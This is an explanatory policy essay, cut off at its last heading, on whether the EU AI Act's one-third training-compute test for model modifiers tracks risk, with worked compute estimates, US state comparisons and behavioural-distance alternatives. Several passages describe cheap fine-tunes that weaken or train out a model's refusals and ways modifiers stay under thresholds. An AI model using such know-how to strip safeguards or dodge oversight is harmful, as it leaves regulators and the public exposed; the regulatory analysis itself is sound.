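# Does the training compute spent on modifying an AI model track the risk the modification creates?

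## What a modification is and how its training compute is counted

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many unrelated tasks, such as translating, writing code and answering questions. The best-known kind is the language models behind chatbots. A few firms build general-purpose models from scratch, at great expense, and far more people modify finished ones. For example, a bank might teach a model the names of its products, or a hobbyist might make one more talkative. AI laws put most duties on the original developer, so lawmakers have had to decide when someone who modifies a model should take on those duties too.

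The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the main example. It requires the provider of a general-purpose model (whoever puts the model on the EU market under its own name) to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act does not specify when a person who modifies a model becomes its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the indicative criterion that a modifier becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. From 2 August 2026 the Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15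 million, whichever is higher.

Training compute is an easily measured proxy for risk, which is hard to measure. To judge how good a proxy it is, one needs to know what people do when they modify a model and how they count the compute they use.

### Weights and the ways of changing them

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that determine which token comes next. They are arranged in a fixed structure called the architecture. During training, a computer runs text through the model and compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, which is called the forward pass. In the backward pass, it works out how far to shift each weight to reduce the error. A developer starts with pre-training, one very long run over trillions of tokens, and then adds shorter runs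 that teach the model to hold a conversation and refuse dangerous requests. The resulting weights are stored in a file, which is about 14 gigabytes for seven billion weights at two bytes each. If the developer lets people download the file, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can change the numbers in it.

A modification is any change to a model's weights after its developer has released it. The base model is the model being changed, and the modifier is the person or firm, other than the original developer, who changes it. The European Commission treats a developer's own later training as another stage in the life of the same model, and it reconsiders who the provider is only when another party modifies the model. Some firms let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights. The Commission then decides case by case who the modifier is, and control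 over the weights may be an important factor.

Fine-tuning is the most common kind of modification. The modifier trains the base model further on more data, often pairs of a request and a good answer, sometimes raw text. Updating every weight in a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many modifiers freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones. The most popular way to do this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The added weights affect the output just as changes to the original weights would.

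In reinforcement learning, the modifier supplies scores instead of answers. The model makes several attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In distillation, the modifier trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually stronger.

Merging can be done without any training. The modifier combines the weights of two or more models with the same architecture, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. Direct weight editing also avoids a long training run, because the modifier calculates which weights to alter and by how much, then overwrites them. Rounding all the weights so that the model needs less memory (quantisation) and deleting some of them (pruning) are similar modifications, though people do both mainly to make models cheaper to run.

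Many methods improve a model's results without changing its weights. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, include better prompts, access to tools and new ways of sampling answers among these methods. They also argue that giving a chatbot memory of its user between conversations changes only the model's input, not the model. Prompt tuning is a borderline case because the modifier trains a short string of numbers that is placed before every input but leaves the weights unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues list it as a fine-tuning method, though a strict definition based on weights would exclude it.

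### Two ways of counting

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point). It is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations per second. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip that can do 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9×10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed.

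That conversion is most of the first method, which works from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

Utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, is the weak point in the formula. A developer can look up its own figure, but an outsider has to guess. In one of its worked examples, the European Commission takes a language model that needed 370,000 hours on H100 chips, with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, assumes 50% utilisation, and gets about 6.5×10²³ FLOP. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, recommend assuming 30% for large language models. With their figure, the same chip-hours give about 4×10²³ FLOP, which differs from the Commission's result by more than the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows.

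The second method ignores the chips and counts operations from the architecture. Sevilla and colleagues reckon two operations per connection (in effect, per weight) for a forward pass. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so the two together cost three times the forward pass alone. Two times three is six, and for a standard language model this gives

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

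The European Commission offers this formula for some large "dense" models, in which every weight works on every token. Newer designs often use only part of the network for each token, and the formula overstates their compute unless one counts only the active part. In *Training compute thresholds*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) list such complex architectures among the difficulties and see a need for standard methods. The research group Epoch AI explains in *Estimation* how it fills its database of models. It prefers to count operations whenever the details are available, because hardware estimates typically require an assumption about utilisation.

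### One hundred examples against two trillion tokens

For a base model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, the second formula gives 6 × 7×10⁹ × 2×10¹², or 8.4×10²² FLOP.

Suppose a modifier fine-tunes the 7-billion-parameter model on 100 examples of 500 tokens each and makes five passes over them. That is 100 × 500 × 5 = 250,000 tokens, so the training takes 6 × 7×10⁹ × 250,000, or about 1×10¹⁶ FLOP.

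| | Training the base model | Fine-tuning on 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 trillion | 250,000 |
| Training compute | 8.4×10²² FLOP | about 1×10¹⁶ FLOP |
| Time on a single A100 at 30% utilisation | about 28 years | under 2 minutes |

The second run uses roughly one eight-millionth of the compute of the first. Errors in the estimates hardly matter when the gap is this large. A wrong guess about utilisation might shift a figure by a factor of two, but the modifier would need to train on about 667 billion tokens, rather than 250,000, to reach a third of the original compute.

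The 6 and the 7 billion appear in both calculations, so they cancel in the division, leaving 250,000 tokens over 2 trillion tokens. For ordinary fine-tuning, the share of the original compute is therefore the number of tokens in the modification divided by the number in the original training. If the model had 70 billion parameters and the same 2 trillion training tokens, fine-tuning it on the same 100 examples would take ten times as much compute, about 1×10¹⁷ FLOP, but the share would still be one eight-millionth. The European Commission gives this scaling with model size as its reason for measuring modifications relative to the base model. A limit set at a fixed number of FLOP would be stricter for people who modify large models than for people who make the same change to small ones.

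Dividing by the base model's tokens makes the share depend on both what the modifier did and how much text the original developer used. The European Commission's list of examples includes two small models, one with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and one with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion. The same 100-example run comes to about one thirteen-millionth of the first model's compute and one 144-millionth of the second's. Someone modifying the second model can therefore train on about eleven times as much text before reaching any given share.

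### What goes into the count

The token ratio works for plain fine-tuning. For other kinds of modification, the total depends on which operations are counted, and the European Commission has two definitions. For ordinary general-purpose models, it counts the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For models with systemic risk, it counts the cumulative compute, which includes nearly everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. Under the cumulative definition, a developer who generates private training data must include the compute used to generate it, including discarded attempts. If a model generates 100 samples and training uses the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

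Suppose a model generates 100 samples of 500 tokens each and is then trained once on the best ten, a procedure that resembles a simple form of reinforcement learning. Generating the samples takes only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, or 100,000 operations per parameter. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, or 30,000 per parameter. The cumulative figure, which includes both steps, is therefore more than four times the narrow one, which includes only training.

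The European Commission leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model in distillation. A student can therefore inherit skills that took a great deal of compute to produce, while its modifier counts only the compute used to train the student and, under the cumulative definition, to generate any private data. When models are merged, however, the Commission adds the training compute of each one to the cumulative total. Averaging two models of 7 billion weights takes perhaps 14 billion operations, about a millionth of the compute used in the 100-example run, but if each model took 8.4×10²² FLOP to train, the merged model's cumulative total is 1.7×10²³ FLOP.

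FLOP is not a sensible measure of some modifications. Pacchiardi and colleagues assessed which measures apply to each common kind of modification: money, compute, quantity of data, variety of data, or some measure of the strength of the change itself. Only the last applies to quantisation.

### The parts of a modified model's risk

The risk that a modified model creates has at least three parts, and each can change while the others stay put.

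Capability is what the model can do at its best, such as finding a flaw in software or planning a laboratory procedure correctly. The second part is propensity and safeguards. Propensity is what the model tends to do, including whether it refuses a dangerous request, and safeguards are whatever the developer added to stop harmful use. Trained refusal is stored in the weights, where a modification can change it. Other safeguards, such as filters on the developer's own website, are outside the weights and are not included in a downloaded file. The third part is who can use the model and for what. If a hospital keeps a fine-tuned model on its own server and a stranger uploads the identical file for anyone to download, the compute spent is the same but the risks are different.

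Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a system's propensities, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They also stress that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. The same number of FLOP therefore produces very different amounts of change depending on the direction, and they advise taking the intended direction into account when predicting behaviour from compute.

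Compute is most firmly connected to the first part. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds for deciding which new models deserve scrutiny, write that more training compute correlates with lower loss (the model's average prediction error), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They add that risk also depends on how many malicious actors there are and how well a society can cope with attacks, neither of which has anything to do with training.

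The link between compute and loss is even weaker for modifications, because the scaling laws that support it describe pre-training. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, partly for that reason and partly because fine-tuning used so little compute by comparison. In 2024 they estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute, and the largest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. Even 1% is 80,000 times the share used by the 100-example run. A rule about modifiers therefore takes the best-known evidence for compute as a yardstick, which comes from pre-training, and applies it to a different kind of training.

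### Misses and false alarms

For training compute to track the risk of a modification, two conditions would have to hold. First, modifications that use more compute should usually create more marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what people could already cause with available models and tools. Second, a compute threshold, an amount or share of compute above which legal duties begin, should separate higher-risk modifications from lower-risk ones with few errors.

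The errors come in two types. A miss is a modification that adds serious risk but falls below the threshold, so no duties apply to the modifier. A false alarm is a modification that exceeds the threshold but adds little or no risk. The European Commission acknowledges both types for a related threshold, the 10²³ FLOP above which it presumes that a model generating text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech can use ten times that much compute, but the Commission treats it as an exception because it can do only one task. The Commission also allows for exceptions below the threshold, when a model turns out to be broadly capable.

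Moving a threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Heim and Koessler describe this trade-off for new models, where a low threshold catches too many and a high one too few. Modifications pose a harder problem if ranking them by compute doesn't rank them by risk. Suppose one modifier spends two minutes weakening a model's refusals and another spends months teaching the same model Icelandic. If the first adds more risk, no threshold can sort them correctly, because any threshold low enough to catch the first also catches the second. Whether real modifications look like this pair is an empirical question, but one such pair guarantees an error wherever the threshold is set, and many would mean many errors.

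A low rate of false alarms proves little by itself, because a threshold that nobody crosses produces no false alarms. The European Commission says that few modifications may meet its criterion at present and describes it as primarily forward-looking. False alarms should therefore be rare for now even if compute had no connection with risk, and most near-term errors should be misses. A good overall correlation between compute and added risk would not settle the matter either, because the two could rise together across thousands of harmless fine-tunes while the few dangerous ones used little compute.

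The two errors also have different consequences. A false alarm on an ordinary model requires the modifier to document the change, account for the new training data and adopt a copyright policy, but only for the modification itself. On a model with systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks, which a small firm may be unable to do. After a miss, the modifier has none of these duties, and the original developer may never learn of the change.

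## The case for a compute threshold

A compute threshold lets a modifier check whether it has legal duties by dividing one number by another. The European Commission wanted conditions that are "simple to check" because many people and firms have to work out whether the AI Act's rules for providers apply to them. It considered a list of capabilities unworkable because general-purpose models do so many different things. It concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, but regards it as the most suitable measure for now. The Commission made this case for its 10²³ FLOP criterion for general-purpose models, then used the same measure in its rule for modifiers.

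The guidelines that contain the rule are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a modifier who ignores them risks a fine. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's client note, dates the guidelines 18 July 2026 in one paragraph and 28 April 2026 in another. The European Commission's download page for the official text, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is dated 18 July 2025, and Mayer Brown describes the same 10²³ FLOP criterion as the 2025 text. The 2026 dates are probably errors, not signs of a revision.

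### The one-third test and the reasons for it

The European Commission started from EU product law. Under its Blue Guide, a handbook on product rules, a product may count as new if someone has overhauled it to change its original performance, purpose or type. Smaller changes leave it the same product. The guidelines apply this principle to AI in paragraph 62, so a modifier takes on the provider's role only when its work brings "a significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses the one-third test in paragraph 63 as its indicator of such a change.

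Each of the Commission's reasons for the test corresponds to a duty. A modification that uses this much compute will probably change how the model behaves, so regulators and the firms that build on the model need documentation of the change. The modifier will also have used a lot of data, so it needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Finally, the Commission believes that the original developer of a model with systemic risk could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would alter that risk. The modifier therefore has to assess and reduce it.

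The reason about data is the strongest. In plain fine-tuning, compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so anyone who uses more than a third of the original training compute has trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did (counting repeats). The reason about changed behaviour is weaker, because the Commission presents it as an expectation, without measurements. An annex to the guidelines lists eight models to support the 10²³ FLOP criterion, but the Commission gives no comparable evidence for choosing a third rather than a tenth or a half.

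The systemic-risk argument for a threshold rests on the original developer being unable to foresee the effects of a large modification. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller ones and allow for them in its own risk assessment, which is plausible for some changes. A developer who releases weights can predict that somebody will try to train out the model's refusals, and it can test beforehand how dangerous the model would be without them. But it cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them, so the prediction only helps if the developer acts on it before release.

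The Commission made the limit a fraction so that it would scale with the cost of modifying a model, and argues that this should not discourage people from modifying small models. It expects more modifiers to exceed the limit as they spend more compute, and says its approach may change with the technology and the market.

It is less clear how strictly to apply the one-third test. The European Commission lists exceptions in both directions for the 10²³ FLOP criterion, but for the one-third test it offers only a general remark that every case needs its own assessment. Its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute, which reads like a fixed rule. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes a case in which the modifier becomes a provider by crossing the threshold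 and also materially changing the model. It advises firms that do not become providers to record why their modifications were not material, which would be unnecessary if the compute fraction alone decided who is a provider.

The difference matters for a small run that weakens safeguards. Someone relying on the FAQ would conclude that such a run brings no duties, while someone relying on paragraph 62 would have to ask whether it had changed systemic risk significantly. That is hard to answer because the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. When a provider argues that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class, the European Commission does not accept existing safeguards as a reason, because it considers them a means of reducing risks the model still poses. By the same logic, removing the safeguards does not move a model into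 the class, since it was there already. Removing them may still make harm much more likely, and the Commission has not said whether that would be a significant change.

### When the modifier does not know the original compute

A modifier can only do the division if it knows how much compute the original developer used, and many developers do not publish the figure. The Act does little to help. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a provider must record its computational resources in the technical file that regulators can request. The separate documentation for firms that build on the model covers matters such as its intended tasks, input and output formats, and training data, but the FAQ does not list compute among them.

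The European Commission therefore added a fallback for modifiers who cannot be expected to know the base model's training compute and cannot estimate it. If the base model is classed as having systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, the cumulative training compute above which the Act presumes that classification. For any other general-purpose model, the limit is a third of 10²³ FLOP.

| Base model | Training compute | Limit under the main test | Limit under the fallback |
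|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no systemic risk | 7.5×10²² FLOP | 2.5×10²² | 3.3×10²² |
| Large, no systemic risk | 5×10²⁴ FLOP | 1.7×10²⁴ | 3.3×10²² |
| Just inside the systemic-risk class | 2×10²⁵ FLOP | 6.7×10²⁴ | 3.3×10²⁴ |
| Far inside the systemic-risk class | 5×10²⁶ FLOP | 1.7×10²⁶ | 3.3×10²⁴ |

The fallback is slightly more lenient than the main test for the smallest model in the table and 50 times stricter for the largest. Suppose two firms make identical modifications to a model that took 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train, each using 10²⁵ FLOP. One firm knows the original training compute, has used 2% of that amount, and has no duties as a provider. The other doesn't know the original figure, has used three times the fallback limit, and must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its systemic risks.

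One argument for a strict default is that it draws out information, because a modifier facing the lower limit has good reason to look for a better figure. But it puts no pressure on the original developer, who could publish the number and loses nothing by keeping it secret. The modifier may be able to estimate the figure from the number of parameters and training tokens, if those are public. Outsiders' estimates can be rough even on the much simpler question of whether a model exceeds a fixed threshold. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a news report on the guidelines, cites Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be.

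The fallback for ordinary models could have been ten times lower. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, reports that the Commission first proposed 10²² FLOP as the level at which a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its example models were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. A fallback of a third of 10²² FLOP would be about 3×10²¹, or roughly 4% of the compute used to train the smallest model in the table.

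### What the modifier has to count

Someone who modifies a systemic-risk model must use the wider, cumulative count, and someone who modifies any other model must use the narrow one. In the example, the modifier generates 100 samples at 2 units of work each and trains on the best ten at 6 units each. The cumulative count is 260 units (200 for generation and 60 for training), while the narrow count is only the 60 for training.

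This makes the one-third test stricter than it looks for modifiers who discard most of the data they generate. If a modifier keeps one sample in ten, each token it trains on takes 26 units of compute in total, compared with 6 for each token of the base model's pre-training. The modifier then reaches a third of the original compute after training on about 8% as many tokens as the original developer did.

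The European Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from anything else on the internet. In the example, a modifier who published all 100 samples could count 60 units instead of 260, although the resulting model would be the same. The Commission also exempts model evaluations, experiments that only inform the researchers, and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning. It counts low-precision operations the same as high-precision ones.

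The largest omission is the compute used to train the teacher model in distillation. Suppose a modifier trains a 7-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of a strong model's output, and the smaller model was originally trained on 2 trillion tokens. The extra training takes one two-thousandth of the student's original training compute. The teacher might have taken 10²⁶ FLOP to train, over a thousand times the student's original training compute, but the count includes none of that compute.

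There are practical reasons not to count the compute used to train the teacher model. The modifier usually doesn't know how much that was, and the same teacher may be used to train thousands of students, so the full amount would count toward the threshold for each one. Someone who trained a tiny model on a few outputs from a strong teacher would exceed the limit.

Estimation error also matters near the threshold, because the Commission accepts an error margin of 30% of the reported estimate. If the compute estimates for the modification and the original training are both off by up to that much, a reported share of exactly one third could mean a true share anywhere between about 18% and 62%. This makes no difference when a run uses a millionth of the original compute, but it would matter to a firm planning its budget around the limit.

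### Dividing responsibility between firms

The one-third test applies only to modifications by outsiders. The European Commission counts later training by the original developer, or by a contractor on its behalf, as part of the same model's life, even if it uses more than a third of the original compute. As the provider, the developer must still keep the documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, assess the risks throughout the model's life.

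The test determines which firm is responsible for a change, as well as how big the change must be to create provider duties. If the original developer runs a small fine-tune that damages the model's refusals, its continuing duties cover the result. If someone else runs the same fine-tune on downloaded weights, they have no duties as a provider, and the original developer's only duty is to have anticipated the change.

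The original developer may also struggle to keep track of modifications. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that both the Commission's template for the training-data summary and the documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice call for information about modified or fine-tuned models. Yet the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original developer anything. A developer that offers fine-tuning through its own service can monitor what customers do, but one that publishes weights has little to rely on beyond the licence terms, and people who want to misuse the model are unlikely to honour a clause asking them to report back.

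### How California and New York count later training

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models", meaning foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer therefore can't keep a model below the threshold by calling its last stage of training a modification.

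That rule adds up the compute and applies a fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations, whereas the EU uses a ratio. It may not make everyone who modifies a frontier model a frontier developer, because the statute defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. On the natural reading, a start-up that uses 10²⁰ operations to fine-tune a model that took 5×10²⁶ to train is outside the law. It would also be outside the EU's main test, having used one five-millionth of the original compute. The two rules differ for a modifier who uses 10²⁵ operations on a base model trained with 2×10²⁵. That is half the original compute, well over the EU limit, but the total is far below 10²⁶.

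New York's legislators tried to cover distillation in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025. It counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. California's definition does not mention distillation, so it misses distilled models trained with too little compute to meet its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a distilled model may need far less than that. But New York's version imposed duties only on large developers, defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. A newcomer who spent $6 million on distillation and nothing else would have had no duties. Legislators have since amended the act to bring it closer to California's, so a firm's current obligations depend on the amended wording.

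Neither state's approach includes a separate test for modifiers. Lawmakers in both states asked which models are large enough to worry about and which firms trained them. The Commission also had to decide when a modification creates a new model, because the AI Act's duties reach far smaller models and its recitals contemplate that a modification can create one.

### The general defence, applied to modifications

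Heim and Koessler make the fullest argument for compute thresholds. They wanted to identify new general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention, and they found compute better suited to this than other proposed metrics. They argue that compute correlates with capability and risk, is easy to measure, is available early, and can be verified by outsiders. They also value its connection with cost, because a firm that can afford an enormous training run can usually afford to comply with regulation.

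A compute threshold has the advantage that it can be applied before training starts, because developers plan their computing budgets in advance, whereas a capability test needs a finished model. The European Commission relies on this when it tells developers to estimate cumulative compute before the main run and to notify it within two weeks if they expect to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Most modifiers can also estimate their compute in advance, because they know the size of their dataset and how many passes they intend to make over it. Reinforcement learning is less predictable, since the modifier may keep going until the scores stop improving.

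Modifiers can easily measure the compute they use themselves. Counting tokens takes almost no effort, while a serious safety evaluation needs specialists and time. Most people who fine-tune a model make harmless changes, and it would be wasteful to have all of them commission tests just to learn that they have no duties. A Commission spokesperson quoted by The Stack called the criterion for general-purpose models fairly straightforward for companies to assess. But the calculation also requires the original model's training compute, which is a problem for the modifier when that figure is secret.

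A regulator can verify the compute used in modifications large enough to meet the one-third test. A third of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 1.9 million hours on H100 chips, using the Commission's assumption of 50% utilisation, and a run of that size leaves contracts, invoices and records at a data centre. Nobody outside could detect a two-minute run on a single chip, but enforcing the test doesn't require that. The link between compute and cost also holds fairly well at this scale, since the run would cost nearly $4 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour.

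For ordinary models that link is looser. A third of 10²³ FLOP takes about 19,000 chip-hours, or some $37,000 at the same price, which a small firm could spend on one project. The duties are correspondingly lighter. If the modifier publishes the result under a free and open-source licence, and meets the Commission's other conditions, it need not write the technical documentation or, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the data it added. Since these duties concern data, and compute tracks the quantity of data, the one-third test is a sensible trigger for them. It is less suited to deciding who must manage dangerous capabilities, because a modification can change the danger without much data.

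Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as an initial filter that leads to notification and closer examination, but they do not think it should determine by itself which safety measures a developer must take. The EU's rules take a similar approach to models that cross a threshold. A modifier that becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model can submit evidence, such as benchmark results, that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The modifier must prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the evidence.

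Modifications below the one-third line normally get no such second look. The Commission can designate a new model as carrying systemic risk even if it used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The guidelines contain no matching procedure for deciding that a small modification has made someone a provider. A threshold works as a filter when the cases below it are mostly safe. A threshold that almost nobody reaches in effect decides the outcome for everyone else, which is the use Heim and Koessler warn against.

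Lowering the fraction would bring the test closer to their idea of a filter, but it would also catch a great many ordinary projects. They estimated in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute, which is already above a limit of, say, 0.5%. The 100-example run would still fall below that limit by a factor of 40,000. Their defence rests on how capability grows with pre-training compute, so it is a good argument for using compute to find powerful new models, but at best an indirect one for using it to find dangerous modifications.

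### Adding up training done in stages

Any compute threshold gives developers a reason to split training into smaller runs. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer trains a model with 6×10²⁵ FLOP, saves the weights, and later trains it with another 6×10²⁵ under a new name. A regulator who counts each run separately would find both under the limit, though the final model has had 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP of training.

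The obvious remedy is to add the compute of earlier runs to each new run's total. California's definition does this for later modifications, and the European Commission does it for a developer's own model by treating every stage as part of one lifecycle. A developer whose model starts below 10²⁵ FLOP must track the total and notify the Commission if later training will take it above that threshold.

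The Commission's one-third test compares the compute "used for the modification" with that of the original model, but the Commission does not say whether successive modifications by outsiders add up. If three unrelated firms modified a model in turn, each using 30% of the compute spent on it so far, the total would reach about 2.2 times the original compute. Whether any of them had become a provider would depend on which model counts as the "original", and the Commission has not defined that for a chain of modifications.

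The first firm's run uses 30% of the first model's compute, the second firm's 39% and the third's 51%. The second and third firms become providers if the threshold is based on the first model's compute, but no firm does if it is based on the compute of the previous firm's model.

The rules also leave a gap near the systemic-risk threshold. When a developer builds on existing weights, the Commission counts the compute behind those weights toward the new model's cumulative total, as it does for merged weights. If a base model used 9×10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, and a modifier adds 2×10²⁴, the total is 1.1×10²⁵, which is over it. But the modifier has added compute equal to only 22% of the original and so isn't a provider, while the original developer's own model remains at 9×10²⁴. On a plain reading, the modified model has enough compute to be presumed to pose systemic risk, but no provider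 has to meet the duties that follow.

Counting the compute used by every owner would close both gaps, but it could be harsh on whoever came last. Someone who added 0.1% more compute to a model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP would take on the heaviest duties in the Act because of work others had done. A narrower rule would have each modifier add up its own runs and those of firms it controls or hires. That would stop a company from splitting one project among its subsidiaries, without combining the runs of unrelated modifiers. Modifiers would have to keep records of earlier runs, which is a small burden for anyone training at this scale.

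Adding up the compute from successive modifications only helps against people who need a lot of compute and want to hide it. A thousand runs the size of the 100-example fine-tune would total only one eight-thousandth of the base model's compute.

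## The case for measuring the change in behaviour

Counting compute measures the work that goes into a modification. A regulator could instead compare the modified model's behaviour with the base model's, and treat the modified model as new if the difference is large enough. The European Commission had a detailed proposal of this kind while it was drafting its guidelines. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, ran a pool of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025. The pool produced six studies, and the one by Pacchiardi and colleagues addressed this question. The Commission settled on the one-third test in July 2025, and the centre released the studies that October. The Pacchiardi study doesn't represent the Commission's position, and it presents behavioural change as one relevant factor, to which law and policy may add others.

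Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no way for a developer to calculate, before release, a limit on how far a given amount of fine-tuning would shift a model's behaviour. They doubted that one would appear soon, because the result depends on training data that the developer hasn't seen. This undercuts the Commission's argument from foresight, which implies that an original developer can predict the effects of a small modification. If they are right, a modification that uses a small share of compute may still have unpredictable effects, and somebody has to test the modified model to find out how its behaviour changed.

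A behavioural test also treats the same change in behaviour alike, whatever method produced it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a catalogue of ways to sidestep the AI Act, describes firms that steer a high-risk system with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so that they can deny having substantially modified it even if the effect is the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues would also apply the same measure to a developer's own update and to an outsider's modification, whereas the one-third test covers only modifications by outsiders.

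### Comparing capability profiles

The paper's preferred method compares two short lists of scores, one for the base model and one for the modified model. The scores come from a companion study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which was meant to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The framework starts from 14 cognitive abilities, derived partly from theories of human intelligence, and keeps four domains. Attention and search is the ability to find relevant information. Comprehension and expression is the ability to understand and produce text or other content. Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction is the ability to generalise from examples and instructions. The fourth domain is quantitative and logical reasoning.

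The testers score a model with a test battery named ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). It contains more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model used written rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question demands, and human reviewers checked the ratings. A tested model's score in a domain is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. When scoring reasoning at level 3, for example, the testers discard every question that demands more than level 3 of some other ability, so that they don't mistake a failure of comprehension for a failure of reasoning.

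Once both models have scores, Pacchiardi and colleagues add up the absolute differences. Suppose a modifier trains a model on mathematics problems, with these results:

| Domain | Base model | Modified model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Comprehension and expression | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 2.8 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 3.5 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
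| **Distance between the profiles** | | | **0.7** |

If the distance exceeds a threshold, the modified model counts as new.

It is hard to say whether 0.7 is a large change. Burden and colleagues suggest calibrating the scale against people, so that one person in 1,000 can answer a question at level 3 and one in 10,000 can answer one at level 4. On that scale, the rise in reasoning from 3.5 to 4.1 takes the model from questions that about one person in 3,200 can answer to questions that about one in 12,600 can. Measuring such rare abilities directly would require testing enormous numbers of people, so Burden and colleagues would extrapolate at the upper levels. The change can also be compared with the differences between existing models they scored. Meta's Llama 3.2 averages 2.35 in its 3-billion-parameter version and 2.63 in its 11-billion-parameter version. Because each average covers four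 scores, a gap of 0.28 means a distance of at least 1.1. The mathematics training has therefore changed the model less than moving up one size in Meta's range would.

Measuring a modification's effect on behaviour directly would be better, and the companion study comes close to doing so. Burden and colleagues scored four Qwen models that the Chinese firm DeepSeek had modified by distillation, and the models' average scores ranged from 2.85 to 4.40. They didn't score the original Qwen models, so we don't know how much distillation changed the scores.

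Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered using only the largest single difference, which is 0.6 in the example. They prefer the sum because it includes changes in every domain and because successive changes in the same direction add up. Suppose a second modifier takes the mathematics model and raises its attention score from 3.0 to 3.6. The sum is 0.7 for the first modification, 0.6 for the second and 1.3 for both together. The largest difference is 0.6 in all three cases, so it is the same for a model with one large change as for a model with two. The sum therefore partly solves the problem of modifications made in stages, which the one-third test leaves open, but a regulator would still have to decide which model in a chain counts as the original.

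The sum also has drawbacks, because it gives the four domains equal weight and picks up measurement error along with real change. If retesting typically moves each score by 0.1, the sum would be 0.4 for an unchanged model, more than half the distance in the example. The authors accept that any threshold must allow for this random variation.

The sum also treats losses and gains alike, so a model that has become worse at reasoning by 0.7 is as far from its original as one that has improved by 0.7. Since skills are much harder to add than to remove, a threshold on total distance would probably flag many damaged models for every improved one. That may be reasonable for the duty to document changes, because a firm building on the model needs to know that its reasoning has deteriorated, but it is a poor way to find new dangers.

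### Comparing answers one by one

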